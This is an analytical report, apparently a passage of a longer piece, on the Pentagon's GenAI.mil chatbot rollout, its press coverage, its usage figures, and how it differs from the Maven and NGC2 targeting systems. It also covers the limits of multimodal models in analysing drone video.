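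The pictures relied on military imagery, partly because a website is hard to photograph. The Pentagon's technology office posted an image of Hegseth on X with the words "I want you to use AI", and Adams's report reproduced it. The slogan recalls the First World War poster in which Uncle Sam recruits for the Army, and it presents logging in to a chatbot as a kind of enlistment. NewsNation illustrated its Ivy Sting article with a photograph of a sergeant beside a Stryker armoured vehicle. An Associated Press photographer had taken it in July 2025 at Sunland Park, New Mexico, on the Mexican border and hundreds of miles from Fort Carson. The vehicle was relevant because Ellis's division was converting Strykers to support the new way of fighting, but the photograph shows neither the exercise nor any AI.

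### Foreign coverage in December and January

Foreign reports from December focused on Google and the scale of the rollout. *Google Gemini to support 3 million US defense staff* (2025), in The Economic Times, one of India's main business newspapers, relied on Bloomberg's reporting. It included Hegseth's line about the future of warfare, but "staff" in the headline describes the users better than "warriors". The article also mentioned that OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic had similar contracts, which made the story partly about competition between American suppliers.

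The European video-game site Gamereactor gave one of the more accurate short accounts. Its *Pentagon launches new AI platform, brings Google's Gemini to the military* said that troops and civilian personnel would use the models for "research, analysis and administrative tasks". *U.S. Launches Own Military AI With Google Gemini*, from the military-equipment site Army Recognition, was less precise. It described a push to spread AI "from staff tasks to operational decision support". GenAI.mil could do staff tasks at its launch, but operational decision support was closer to what Michael hoped for later. Google's suggestion that employees might draft risk assessments for operational planning does give the description some basis. The headline also misleads in calling the product the country's "own military AI", because the model was Google's and businesses were already using it.

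Grok was already in the news when Hegseth spoke at SpaceX in January, because users of Musk's chatbot had been making sexualised images of real people without their consent and several governments had banned it or objected. The Australian outlet Cyber Daily's *Send nudes* (2026) opened with the bans and called Hegseth an "ex-Fox News talking head". Capacity's *Pentagon to weave Musk's AI into military networks as UK probe looms* (2026) put a British investigation in its headline, alongside the Pentagon's plan to use Grok on systems that handle sensitive defence data.

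American journalists also connected the Grok scandal to Hegseth's plans. An Associated Press story on the website of WYSU (2026), a public radio station in Ohio, reported the "global outcry" over Grok immediately after Hegseth's promise to put leading models on every network. The change in coverage from December to January therefore probably had more to do with the scandal at xAI than with foreign hostility to the Pentagon. Google had no comparable scandal in the week of the launch.

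Politics made some difference to the emphasis. The conservative American outlet Washington Examiner's *Hegseth to partner with Musk's Grok for 'AI exploitation' in Pentagon* (2026) opened with the Pentagon "extending its artificial intelligence network" and soon gave Hegseth's view that the change was "long overdue". The Associated Press described the same plan as an effort to feed as much military data as possible into a technology that was still developing. This summary is fair, since Hegseth spent much of the speech on data, and it covered a part of the plan that the argument over Grok tended to overshadow.

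International Business Times UK's *Musk Hosts Defense Secretary At SpaceX Days After $739M Contract* focused more on money and spectacle. It reported that Musk wanted to "make Star Trek real" and that Hegseth repeated the words and gave a Vulcan salute. The headline hints at favouritism, but the visit's timing is weak evidence of it, since SpaceX was already one of the Pentagon's most important contractors. Citing Fox Business, the article also wrongly stated that the department would deploy Grok and Gemini across all classified and unclassified networks that month. Hegseth had given January as the date only for Grok's arrival on GenAI.mil.

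American officials and broadcasters used an arms race with China to explain the urgency. TMTPost, a Chinese business and technology site, reported the speech briefly and without alarm in *Musk's AI Tool Grok to be Integrated into Pentagon Networks* (2026). The article mentioned the scrutiny of Grok's sexual imagery, then listed the aims of Hegseth's strategy, including less bureaucracy and American military dominance. A reader in Beijing could learn the main points within two days of the speech, which shows how openly the Pentagon announced its plans. However, one short item in English is no guide to what Chinese commanders think.

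Several of these foreign reports relied on American ones. The Economic Times cited Bloomberg, and International Business Times UK cited Fox Business, so their agreement with those outlets adds no independent support for the Pentagon's claims. The scandal that dominated the January coverage gave the Pentagon good reason to question xAI's safeguards before trusting the company with sensitive data, but it had little bearing on whether Grok could summarise a supply report correctly or help win a battle.

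## The critics' case that an office tool was described as a weapon

Critics of the launch agreed that Hegseth had described a chatbot in the language of combat, but they objected for different reasons. The technology sites 404 Media and Gizmodo thought GenAI.mil was office software and that Hegseth was exaggerating when he called it the future of warfare. Anti-war and left-wing outlets believed him and were alarmed, because they expected the military to use the software in deciding whom to attack.

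### The complaint that the language was inflated

404 Media pointed out that Hegseth did not talk about weapons in his announcement. It summed up what he did talk about as "Office work, basically." That label is mostly fair, though it fits the image analysis worst, since studying drone footage is not office work. 404 Media also wrote that he had discussed "spreadsheets and videos", but in the line it quotes he mentions research, documents, video and imagery, not spreadsheets.

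Gizmodo called the announcement "full of platitudes and short on details" and guessed that people would mostly use the tool to draft emails, at least at first. The complaint about detail was fair. When Axios asked what Pentagon employees could do that they couldn't do before, a department spokesperson did not immediately respond, and Google sent a link to the department's own press release. The following week, DefenseScoop sent detailed questions to Michael's office and had no answers when it published *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025). Press offices are often slow, so this doesn't prove that the tool could do little. But Hegseth had just told three million people to start using it immediately, so his department should have been able to explain what it did.

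The best evidence for this complaint is Google's own account of the product. Google Cloud wrote that Gemini for Government supports agencies' "unclassified business processes". Apart from risk assessments for operational planning, all the uses it suggested are ordinary office tasks, such as summarising handbooks and speeding up contracts.

However, Google had reason to make the product sound harmless, because some of its employees object to military work, as well as a supplier's usual reason to make it sound impressive. Its announcement does make a few bigger claims. One is "improving real-time decision-making", which could mean anything from approving an invoice to directing a battle, and the announcement gives no example.

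The Pentagon answered the charge of exaggeration by saying that office work was only the beginning. DefenseScoop reported that Michael presented intelligence and warfighting as main uses alongside office work at the launch-day conference. This is a reasonable defence of the plan, but it does not justify Hegseth's claim that the future of American warfare "is here", because the product he was introducing was a chatbot on an unclassified network.

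Hegseth described the tool more accurately to his own workforce. *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025) reports that he called Gemini the first of several "enterprise AI applications" in his memo to staff. By June 2026, officials were openly describing how they used the site to write reports to Congress, according to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026).

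### The complaint that the Pentagon meant it

DeCamp, the news editor of Antiwar.com, reported Hegseth's announcement with little comment and then turned to Gaza. Citing 972 Magazine, he wrote that Israel had used AI programs for targeting there. One, "Where's Daddy", tracked particular people so that Israeli forces could bomb them when they entered their family homes, and the strikes killed many women and children. DeCamp linked this to Google, which had provided AI tools to Israel's defence ministry and armed forces in the weeks after the attack of 7 October 2023, but he acknowledged that it was unclear which company's technology Israel had used to create the targeting systems.

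The comparison is a reasonable warning about what armed forces do with AI once they have it, but it is weak evidence about GenAI.mil. A program like "Where's Daddy" needs constant data on people's locations, while GenAI.mil offered conversation, document search and web search. The Marine Corps lists the Maven Smart System, which helps identify targets, as a separate platform.

*Hegseth Says Pentagon Project Will Put Artificial Intelligence 'Into the Hands'* (2025), an article on the left-wing news site *Common Dreams*, relayed an account of GenAI.mil by the journalist Jessica Burbank and Drop Site News, an investigative outlet. A Pentagon source told Burbank that employees had received a list of dos and don'ts that barred using GenAI for decisions about attribution (working out who carried out an attack), targeting or threat evaluation "without human validation". The source took this to mean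 that someone could read the AI's answer and approve a missile strike.

The source is right that a ban on doing something without a check implies that people may do it with one. How worrying that is depends on the check. An analyst who goes back to the original evidence may catch the software's mistake, while one who reads a confident paragraph and agrees with it probably won't. The line the source quoted sets no standard for the check. However, details of a real target are usually classified, so a user could rarely have entered them without breaking another rule. At most, the list shows that whoever wrote it thought people might try.

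The Pentagon's own news service accidentally gave an example of poor checking. Lopez reported that the tool listed analysing satellite images among its abilities and that it reminds users to double-check its answers. Lopez wrote that Hegseth had "provided that validation" in his email. But the lines Lopez quoted from the email are about office tasks and don't confirm that the tool can analyse satellite images. No harm came of the mistake, but it shows how easily someone can treat a senior person's approval as proof that an answer is correct.

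Raw Story's *Explosive leak reveals shocking new use of AI in Trump's Pentagon* (2025) went much further than Burbank's account, reporting that the new tool "will help the agency identify and engage military targets". It based this on the same "don't", and so presented a restriction as the tool's purpose. Common Dreams and Raw Story both relied on Burbank's one anonymous source, so their agreement doesn't corroborate the source's account. Common Dreams also repeated a claim that the site already included extensions to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, when Gemini was the only model available.

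The most persuasive evidence in the Common Dreams article was the Pentagon's own text on GenAI.mil, which described an "end state" in which the armed forces have generative AI "fully integrated as a native capability into every aspect of operations". That goal goes beyond a tool for summarising handbooks. However, the most alarmed critics tended to report it as something the department had already achieved.

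### Whether the January 2026 strategy leaves out ethics

These critics had stronger grounds to object to Hegseth's strategy memo. Defense One reported that the memo "omits any mention of ethical use of AI" and casts suspicion on the idea of responsible AI. Both points are correct. The memo never uses the words "ethics" or "ethical", and the heading of its paragraph on "Responsible AI" replaces "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism".

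Defense One went too far in listing responsible AI and ethical considerations among the "blockers" that Hegseth wanted to eliminate. The Department of War's memo names obstacles to data sharing, security approvals, testing and certification, contracting, and hiring, but not ethics. Hegseth did add "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", and told staff to approach risk trade-offs and "other subjective questions as if we were at war". An official who wanted to skip an ethics review could cite either phrase, so Defense One's reading is a plausible inference, but Hegseth did not write it. The inclusion of testing is at least as troubling as the omission of ethics, because inadequately tested software can get people killed whatever its users' principles.

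The Pentagon adopted its AI Ethical Principles in 2020. CDAO pledged on its *Responsible AI* web page, which predates the strategy, not to develop or deploy AI that did not align with them. Hegseth did not repeal the principles in his memo, but he ordered CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with it, which could weaken the principles without any announcement. Defense One conceded that he had not explicitly rescinded the department's preference for "meaningful human control" over autonomy in war either, but it worried that commanders would interpret the phrase differently or ignore it. Its headline claim that "Ethics are out" is therefore stronger than the memo supports. Still, ethics is absent from the strategy, and its standing in the department is less certain than before.

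Hegseth's reply was in effect his "any lawful use" rule for contracts, under which the law is a sufficient limit. The serious argument for this is that the law of war already forbids deliberate attacks on civilians and binds a commander whether or not AI is involved. But the law offers little guidance on how reliable software must be before a commander depends on it. Ethical principles and testing rules exist to answer that kind of question. This gap matters most for the strategy's combat projects, such as the AI agents that would help with the steps leading to a strike, and less for GenAI.mil, which Hegseth listed under enterprise.

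### What staff worried about

People inside the department had more practical concerns. Some took the launch-day pop-up for a cybersecurity test. It had a stylised logo, a quotation about victory, a link and the words "I want YOU to use AI". A senior Army official told DefenseScoop that people in the official's office had wondered whether an adversary had hacked their computers. They were right to be suspicious, since security training teaches people to avoid unexpected messages with links and urgent instructions. Hegseth's memo and video confirmed that day that the pop-up was genuine.

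They did not settle how people should use the tool. The launch release promised free training, and Lopez gave the address of an online course, but staff told DefenseScoop that they had received no formal training and little guidance beyond a ban on uploading personal data. Both accounts can be true if the lessons existed but nobody showed staff where to find them. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force said he would not use the site until someone told him which tasks it was for. Michael came close to conceding the point in June 2026, when he blamed low early use partly on confusion about where to find the tool, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (2026).

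Several people asked where their questions went, who could see them and whether the companies would train models on them. Google had answered the last question on launch day with a promise about its public models, but it was still unclear how long the system would keep a conversation and who inside the department could read it. Tyler Saltsman, an Army veteran whose company, EdgeRunner AI, builds military AI systems, warned that people naturally paste in too much, including planning details and tactics, to get a better answer. He has a commercial interest in such doubts, but several service members shared them.

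The risks have since grown. In January 2026 the Marine Corps barred all personally identifiable information from the site, but by late November users could enter 36 categories of it, including Social Security numbers, birth dates and financial information, according to Semper Admin's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, a guide for Marines. Health records and classified material remain forbidden.

Staff also disagreed about quality. A senior Army official thought Gemini was one of the best models the department had provided, if not the best. A defense official said people were "furious" that the site could do less than NIPRGPT, the chatbot it was replacing. The same official objected that the tool drew on web content by default, a feature the CDAO had advertised as a safeguard. The official called this "catastrophic for accuracy" in work that needs verifiable sources, because untrained users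 would not know they could turn it off. Google replied with a link to a document about how it curates its index and did not answer DefenseScoop's specific questions.

Both supporters and sceptics of the tool worried about its use in command decisions. An infantry corporal had used it to write standard operating procedures for his company and won praise from his superiors. He still said he would not want to see officers let AI make decisions for them, because human judgement would help him "get home to my wife and kid in wartime". Others asked whether troops should use it to assess the risks of a rifle range or analyse the weather for a drone flight, and who would be to blame if a mistake killed someone. The Marine Corps says the user is accountable, but that does little to prevent such mistakes.

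These examples show that "office work" can still cause harm. Google itself lists risk assessments among the uses, and a bad one can lead to injuries even if no AI is used in a weapon.

### Why both complaints cannot be fully right

The two groups of critics quoted many of the same lines from Hegseth, but their complaints depend on opposite facts. The comparison with Gaza fails if GenAI.mil was only good for paperwork, because it was then not helping anyone choose targets. If it was helping to choose targets, Hegseth's talk of warfare was accurate, and 404 Media and Gizmodo were wrong to play it down. 404 Media and Gizmodo had the better case about what the product was in December 2025, but the alarmed critics had the stronger case about what the department intended to do next.

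Milder versions of the two complaints are compatible. GenAI.mil could be an office tool, and calling it a weapon could still be dangerous if that led people to trust it with decisions it was not fit for. The staff who spoke to DefenseScoop showed little sign of this, and most were unsure how far to trust it. But officials have kept up the comparison with weapons. Graham reported that in September 2026 the Pentagon's top AI officer answered calls to slow AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach".

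By then the alarmed critics had something more serious than the chatbot to object to. In spring 2026 Google agreed to provide its models for classified work, and the Pentagon announced that Google and seven other companies had accepted "lawful operational use" of their technology, according to the Washington Examiner. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, had spent two months trying to prevent Google's deal. He called it "shameful" and wrote that Google could not veto how the government used its models and had agreed to modify safety filters on request, Fortune (2026) reported.

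Google replied that it still opposed using AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*, an article from SOAA, a special-operations association, reports that the contract contains similar words and extends them to target selection. Critics told Axios that such language is not legally binding. Even if it were, it would have the same gap as the "don't" that Burbank's source described. It allows AI to help select targets as long as a person provides "appropriate" oversight, and the parties could disagree about what that requires.

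## Is GenAI.mil used for fighting or for office work?

Nearly all the uses of GenAI.mil that officials described in its first year were office work. American forces also used AI heavily in combat in 2026, during the war with Iran, but officials credited the Maven Smart System, which runs on classified networks. 404 Media and Gizmodo were therefore right about the website. The critics who feared AI targeting had a real concern, but it applied to Maven rather than to GenAI.mil, which Hegseth had launched in December.

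### How many people use it

Officials gave out new user counts every month or two, but the counts measure different things.

- **February 2026.** The site passed one million "unique users" within two months of its launch, the Department of War announced. A count of unique users includes each person once, whether they logged in once or every day.
- **May 2026.** The site had 1.3 million users, who had sent more than 57 million prompts (questions or instructions to a model), according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026).
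- **12 June 2026.** Michael said that 1.5 million people were "using AI every day", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026).
- **26 June 2026.** More than 1.6 million people "have used" the site, CDAO (2026) wrote.
- **2 July 2026.** The total was almost 1.7 million, according to Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*.
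- **22 September 2026.** James Mazol, Michael's deputy, said that 1.7 million people had used the site and that about half a million were "power users", who seemed to use generative AI "pretty much every day". Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, reported both figures.
- **The same week.** The Pentagon's top AI officer said the site had drawn more than two million users in one week, Graham reported.

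The two September totals conflict, because a site can't have more users in one week than it has had in total. Mazol was probably repeating an old number. The total had already reached almost 1.7 million at the start of July, and Fortune (2026) still gave 1.7 million on 1 September, just after the site added ChatGPT and Grok. The new models may then have brought in several hundred thousand people whom Mazol's figure left out. Alternatively, one of the officials may have been counting visits or accounts instead of people.

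Michael's claim about daily use is harder to defend. By 22 May, users had sent about 57 million prompts in 164 days, or roughly 350,000 a day. Even at one prompt each, 1.5 million daily users three weeks later would have had to send more than four times that average. Michael said "AI", not "GenAI.mil", so he may have included other tools, but Mazol's figure of half a million is much more plausible. It is also impressive, since it means that about one person in six was using the software daily within ten months.

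The remaining users can't be using it much. The May figures average about 44 prompts per person since launch, or two a week for someone who joined on the first day, and the power users must account for a large share of those. Use may also have dropped after the first two months. CDAO's website lists one million users and nearly 40 million prompts as a 2026 milestone. If both numbers date from February, people sent nearly 40 million prompts in the first two months and only about 17 million in the next three. But CDAO did not date the prompt count, which may come from later in the spring.

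Officials usually compared these totals with a starting point of 80,000 AI users, but they disagreed about the date of that figure. Mazol placed it at the start of Trump's second term in January 2025. Michael placed it in December 2025, though in May he had said "a year ago", according to Smith (2026), in *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*. Growth was fast whichever date is right, but it was not entirely voluntary. Hegseth had ordered everyone to log in, and within two months all but one of the military services had made the site their standard AI platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*.

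None of these numbers measures military effect. A sergeant who uses the software every morning to reword emails adds more prompts to the total than a planner who uses it once and finds a fatal gap in a supply plan. To show an effect, the Pentagon would have to compare the speed and mistakes of units doing the same task with and without the software. Hegseth ordered "mission impact metrics" in his January strategy, but the figures officials quoted in public were for users, prompts and agents.

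### What people do with it

Michael gave the fullest account of how employees use the site in a June appearance at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. He said employees were finding they could use it to write job descriptions, and that someone who had to send Congress an annual report could upload the papers and get a draft. Work that took 200 hours of staff time would take five, he said.

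That would be a fortyfold improvement, but the saving would be small for the Pentagon as a whole. The department sent Congress about 1,400 reports in 2020, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026). If each took 195 fewer hours, the department would save 273,000 hours a year, or the work of about 140 full-time employees in a workforce of three million. Michael's numbers were also illustrative rather than measured, and he didn't say whether the five hours included checking the draft.

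Jacob Glassman, an official in Michael's office, said one team had too few people to write such a report, so he told them to use GenAI.mil and do their best. A week later, he said, they told him it was "the best report we've written in the past five years". The team was judging its own work. Congress uses these reports to oversee the department, so a better test would be whether congressional staff found them accurate.

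Other documented uses are similar. DefenseScoop published a photograph of a contracting officer at Fort Hood in Texas who uses the site to support contract work. In June CDAO began moving GAMECHANGER, its search engine for more than 50,000 defence policy documents, into GenAI.mil. The office wrote that GAMECHANGER often cut research "from months down to hours". Faster search is valuable in a large organisation, where finding the current version of a regulation can take a long time, though months is hard to believe.

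Since March 2026, users have also been able to build AI agents with Agent Designer, a Google tool that requires little or no coding skill. These agents are assistants for repeated tasks, such as listing the action items from a meeting, and most are probably less independent than the word "agent" suggests. In April, Glassman said that staff had built 100,000 of them. In June, Michael said "more than 100,000", and two weeks later CDAO wrote of "hundreds of thousands", so the office may have counted differently or rounded up.

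Glassman's account of the agents comes closest to describing a wartime role for GenAI.mil. He said the site had been critical to the department during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Many civilian employees had left under a programme that encouraged federal workers to resign, the war then created more work, and the agents helped the remaining staff keep up. The agents therefore contributed to the war indirectly, as a payroll office does. This gives some support to the Pentagon's claim that efficiency helps the fighting force, but Glassman did not describe an agent that planned or directed an attack.

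The GenAI.mil Task Force is the best candidate for a use closer to combat. Collins (2026) reports in *Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption* that CDAO set it up in May 2026 to put technical experts inside operational units. Army Captain Ryan Hetrick and Air Force Captain Anthony McHugh lead it. At Fort Bragg, its members worked inside the 82nd Airborne Division, which is trained to deploy at short notice, and the XVIII Airborne Corps, the headquarters above it. Michael's office wrote on LinkedIn that the aim was to shorten workflows "from days to minutes".

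The post does not specify the workflows. A division preparing to deploy has to produce loading lists, training records, medical forms and schedules as well as battle plans, and an unclassified tool can do far more with the paperwork than with the plans. The same corps reportedly used generative AI to speed up its operations orders for Southern Command. If it wrote those orders with GenAI.mil, that would be the strongest evidence that people use the site for military planning. The task force's other known projects were a software competition, in which it beat 56 other teams, and work with the White House group for the football World Cup.

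### Where the Pentagon itself files GenAI.mil

In the January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth listed GenAI.mil as an enterprise project, separate from the three warfighting projects. In the announcement three days later, the Department of War said the strategy would "strengthen battlefield decision-making" in warfighting and "modernize daily workflows" in enterprise operations.

The Army had made the same distinction within days of the launch. "There are no algorithms in foxholes – yet," wrote Heininger (2025) in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*. She put GenAI.mil among the tools that streamline the Army's processes and wrote that AI's effect on soldiers and commanders at the front was "still taking shape". When someone asked Michael in June about the risk of errors, he said that the site was at this stage for "the average employee" and not for Central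 Command's warfighters, and compared its rules to those for a web browser. These descriptions are more believable than the launch video because officials gain nothing by making their flagship product sound ordinary.

However, the strategy's label for GenAI.mil doesn't control what three million people type into it. The strategy also calls for GenAI.mil to offer leading models "at all classification levels". This was still a plan by late September 2026. Mazol said the department was "going to" put frontier models on its secret and top secret networks and into its most restricted programmes.

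### Late models

The site also added other companies' models much more slowly than Hegseth had said it would. On 12 January he promised that Grok would arrive that month. It arrived on 31 August, seven months late, on the same day as ChatGPT. Until then, GenAI.mil had offered models from only one company for almost nine months. The Pentagon and OpenAI had announced on 9 February that ChatGPT would be added, in OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). In June it was still expected in "early July", according to Kelley and Konkel's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (2026).

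This took seven times as long as the 30 days Hegseth's own strategy allowed for new models. He had argued that speed decides wars, and had written in the strategy that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". The comparison is slightly unfair, since approving a new supplier takes more work than updating a product already on the site. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that ChatGPT went through months of security testing, and the Grok scandal in January was a good reason to examine that model carefully. The delay suggests that the ordinary security process survived Hegseth's campaign against "blockers", which may be a good thing.

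Officials said at the launch that GenAI.mil would include Anthropic's Claude, but a dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance ended the plan, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. Anthropic sued, and in late August a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon's actions were "illegal and baseless".

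The new models are for the same kind of work as Gemini. Lopez writes in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that ChatGPT Mil, the Pentagon's version, supports "document-heavy unclassified work" in planning, policy, logistics and administration. A department official told Vincent that the wider choice of models would help warfighters "safeguard the nation against any threat". A person familiar with OpenAI's work instead gave the example of filling out travel forms.

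### What Maven and NGC2 do

Maven began in 2017 as a way to deal with video from American drones in Iraq and Afghanistan, which recorded more than analysts could watch, leaving some of it unseen. Stanley, who led the project before he ran the AI office, said that people who stare at screens "get tired, they get distracted, they miss things", as quoted by DefenseScoop (2026). Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main contractor.

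The clearest public account of the current system is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Maven does three main jobs.

1. It gathers data that used to sit in separate systems and shows it on one map. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it from 179 sources in 2024, including drone video, radar and intercepted signals.
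2. Computer-vision models, which learn to recognise objects in images, search the video and pictures for possible targets. People check the labels.
3. It matches a target with aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, ranks the options, and lets a user send the order and watch the result.

Getting the data together may matter as much as the AI. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said analysts once spent 97% of their time on this and 3% on analysis. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people from the XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Exercises are easier than war, because the enemy jams the network or hides from drones only if the organisers arrange it, but a hundredfold difference in staff is still too large to dismiss.

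Maven also contains large language models, the same kind of software that people use on GenAI.mil. An analyst can ask questions about the battlefield in ordinary English, request possible courses of action, or look for patterns in thousands of detections. Whether a language model is an office tool or part of a weapons system therefore depends less on the model than on the data and equipment engineers connect to it. Until 2026 these Maven features ran on Anthropic's Claude. By September the Pentagon was preparing to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

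Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to Mazol in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). They work in every combatant command (the headquarters that run American operations in a region or field), on the Joint Staff and in the services, and NATO allies use the system too. The Army has planned an eight-hour course for Maven operators, according to *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (U.S. Army). By September, about 17 times as many people had tried GenAI.mil as used Maven, but Maven has far more to do with fighting.

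Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the software in the Ivy Sting exercises that NewsNation covered, works at a lower level. Army staffs have long used separate programs for artillery, intelligence, supplies and troop movements, and have had to copy information between them. NGC2 puts the data in a shared store that different apps can read, so a division's headquarters and its smaller units see the same positions, targets and ammunition stocks. In an artillery mission, a soldier or drone reports a target, the software shows which guns can reach it, a commander approves the shot, and the gun crew receives the order on a screen.

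The 4th Infantry Division was the first large unit to try NGC2. DefenseScoop reported in September 2026 that III Armored Corps was receiving a basic version, so NGC2 was still spreading through the Army after the war with Iran had made Maven famous.

### AI in the war with Iran

Officials and analysts named Maven more often than any other system in accounts of the Iran war. According to CSIS, American forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as would have been possible before Maven. Stanley said it helped them strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. CSIS also cites press reports that the military used Claude through Maven during the war, and through another Palantir system in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

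These figures are much better evidence of AI in warfare than any count of GenAI.mil users, but they have a similar weakness. The number of targets struck also depends on how many aircraft and missiles were available and how long planners had prepared. It doesn't show how many targets were correctly identified, how many strikes hit civilians, or how far the strikes advanced the war's aims.

Officials also gave different accounts of AI's part in choosing targets. Michael said that a specialist group still drew up the target lists "independent of AI", and that AI helped decide when to strike, given the weather and the positions of American and allied forces. But in the Pentagon's demonstrations of Maven, a user picks a target that the AI has detected. Both accounts may be accurate, because planners can list fixed sites such as air bases before a war, while software watches for launchers and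 vehicles that move during it. Michael's phrase "independent of AI" covers only the lists, so it does not mean that AI found no targets in Iran.

Meanwhile Maven has been moving towards office work. In September Stanley said the department was adding supply chains, budgets and unit readiness to it (Defense One, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026). The war had shown that planners needed a better view of how many munitions they would have over the next 90 days. He told another audience that the department was "really good" at tactical uses of AI but not good at connecting its supply data. The Marine Corps widened its access to Maven on 1 October (Vincent, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, 2026).

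Stanley's remarks offer a better argument for office AI than the Pentagon's slogans did, because a force that runs out of missiles will lose no matter how quickly it finds targets. But the department gave that supply work to Maven, its combat system. Fighting and administration are becoming harder to separate mostly because Maven is taking on administrative work. There is much less sign of GenAI.mil, the office chatbot, taking on combat.

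### From drone video to strike

To see where GenAI.mil fits, suppose an American drone films a truck that may be carrying a missile launcher. The steps follow CSIS's description of Maven, and the last column applies GenAI.mil's Impact Level 5 (IL5) rules, which forbid classified data.

| Step | What happens | Could GenAI.mil help? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect | The video reaches a classified network, alongside radar and intercepted signals | No, because the site may not hold this data |
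| 2. Detect | A computer-vision model finds the truck and puts a yellow box around it | No, because the video never reaches the site |
| 3. Check | An analyst accepts or rejects the label and compares other sources | Only with general questions, such as what this type of launcher looks like |
| 4. Look around | Staff check for civilians and friendly troops near the truck | Only with general material, such as a summary of a public manual |
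| 5. Choose a weapon | Maven ranks aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel | No, because the positions of the target and the forces are classified |
| 6. Decide | A commander approves the strike and a user sends the order | No |
| 7. Review | Drones and other sensors show what the strike did | Not with the damage assessment, but with unclassified paperwork such as spare-parts requests and travel claims |

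The general questions in steps 3 and 4 deserve more attention. An analyst who isn't sure how to tell a launcher from a fuel tanker could ask Gemini without typing anything classified. If the answer is wrong and the analyst believes it, it could lead to a strike on the wrong truck, even though nobody broke a data rule. A textbook can also mislead, but Gemini writes a fluent answer to the analyst's exact question.

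Users could legally upload some video to GenAI.mil, because footage from a training range or a commercial satellite is often unclassified. Hegseth promised that the tool would analyse video and imagery. But a user would have to upload a clip and wait for an answer, whereas Maven receives live feeds and is connected to the people who can order a strike.

Moving GenAI.mil to secret networks would remove the data barrier in steps 3 to 5. This would take considerable work because, according to Michael, secret material needs a purpose-built cloud cut off from all other systems. GenAI.mil would then have a capable model that could lawfully read a target file. The model still couldn't receive the drone's feed or aircraft positions until engineers connected it to those sources, as Palantir did when it built Claude into Maven.

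## Can AI models analyse video and images quickly and reliably?

General AI models such as Gemini can usually describe a picture or summarise a video faster than a person can. They are much less reliable at tasks that matter in military imagery, such as finding small objects, counting them and marking exactly where they are. Hegseth promised that GenAI.mil would analyse video and imagery "at unprecedented speed", but he didn't mention accuracy in the lines reporters quoted from his video.

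Lopez reported that GenAI.mil also listed satellite-image analysis among its abilities, but a chatbot can list tasks that it does poorly. Neither Lopez nor the launch release gave accuracy figures for imagery. The file types that the Marine Corps listed in January 2026 did not include video, so it is unclear whether the site accepted video then. Google's documentation and tests of similar models are more informative.

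### How a model processes video

A multimodal model, which takes in images, video or sound as well as text, receives a video as a series of still frames. Software picks out these frames at regular intervals, converts each one into tokens (the units of data a model processes) and gives them to the model with the user's question. The model answers from those tokens, so it has no images of what happened between the sampled frames.

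Gemini models receive one frame per second of video by default, according to Google Cloud's *Video understanding*, a guide for developers. At that rate, an hour of video becomes 3,600 frames. If a drone camera records 30 frames a second, the model receives one in 30 of them.

Sampling one frame per second matters little for a truck that stays parked in view for ten minutes, because the truck appears in about 600 frames. But it can miss brief events. If a muzzle flash lasts 0.4 seconds and could start at any moment, there is a 60% chance that no sampled frame shows it. Google Cloud warns that fast action "might lose detail" and suggests slowing down such clips.

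Developers can also raise the sampling rate. At 2.5 frames a second, the samples are 0.4 seconds apart, so one would catch the flash, but the model would have to process 2.5 times as many frames. Even then, a single frame may not be enough to tell a gunshot from sunlight on a windscreen.

The amount of detail in each frame is limited too. Gemini 3 models use 70 tokens per video frame by default, about as many as for 50 words of text. At the high setting, they use 280. An hour of video uses 252,000 tokens at the default setting and about a million at the high setting. Google says in a separate guide that models with a context window of one million tokens can take up to three hours of video at low resolution or one hour at high resolution.

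If the tokens covered a frame evenly, each would represent about 1.4% of the picture at the default setting and 0.36% at the high setting. Real models combine information from neighbouring areas, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they help explain why a tank filmed from high altitude, which may fill well under 1% of the frame, is much harder to recognise than one that fills the screen.

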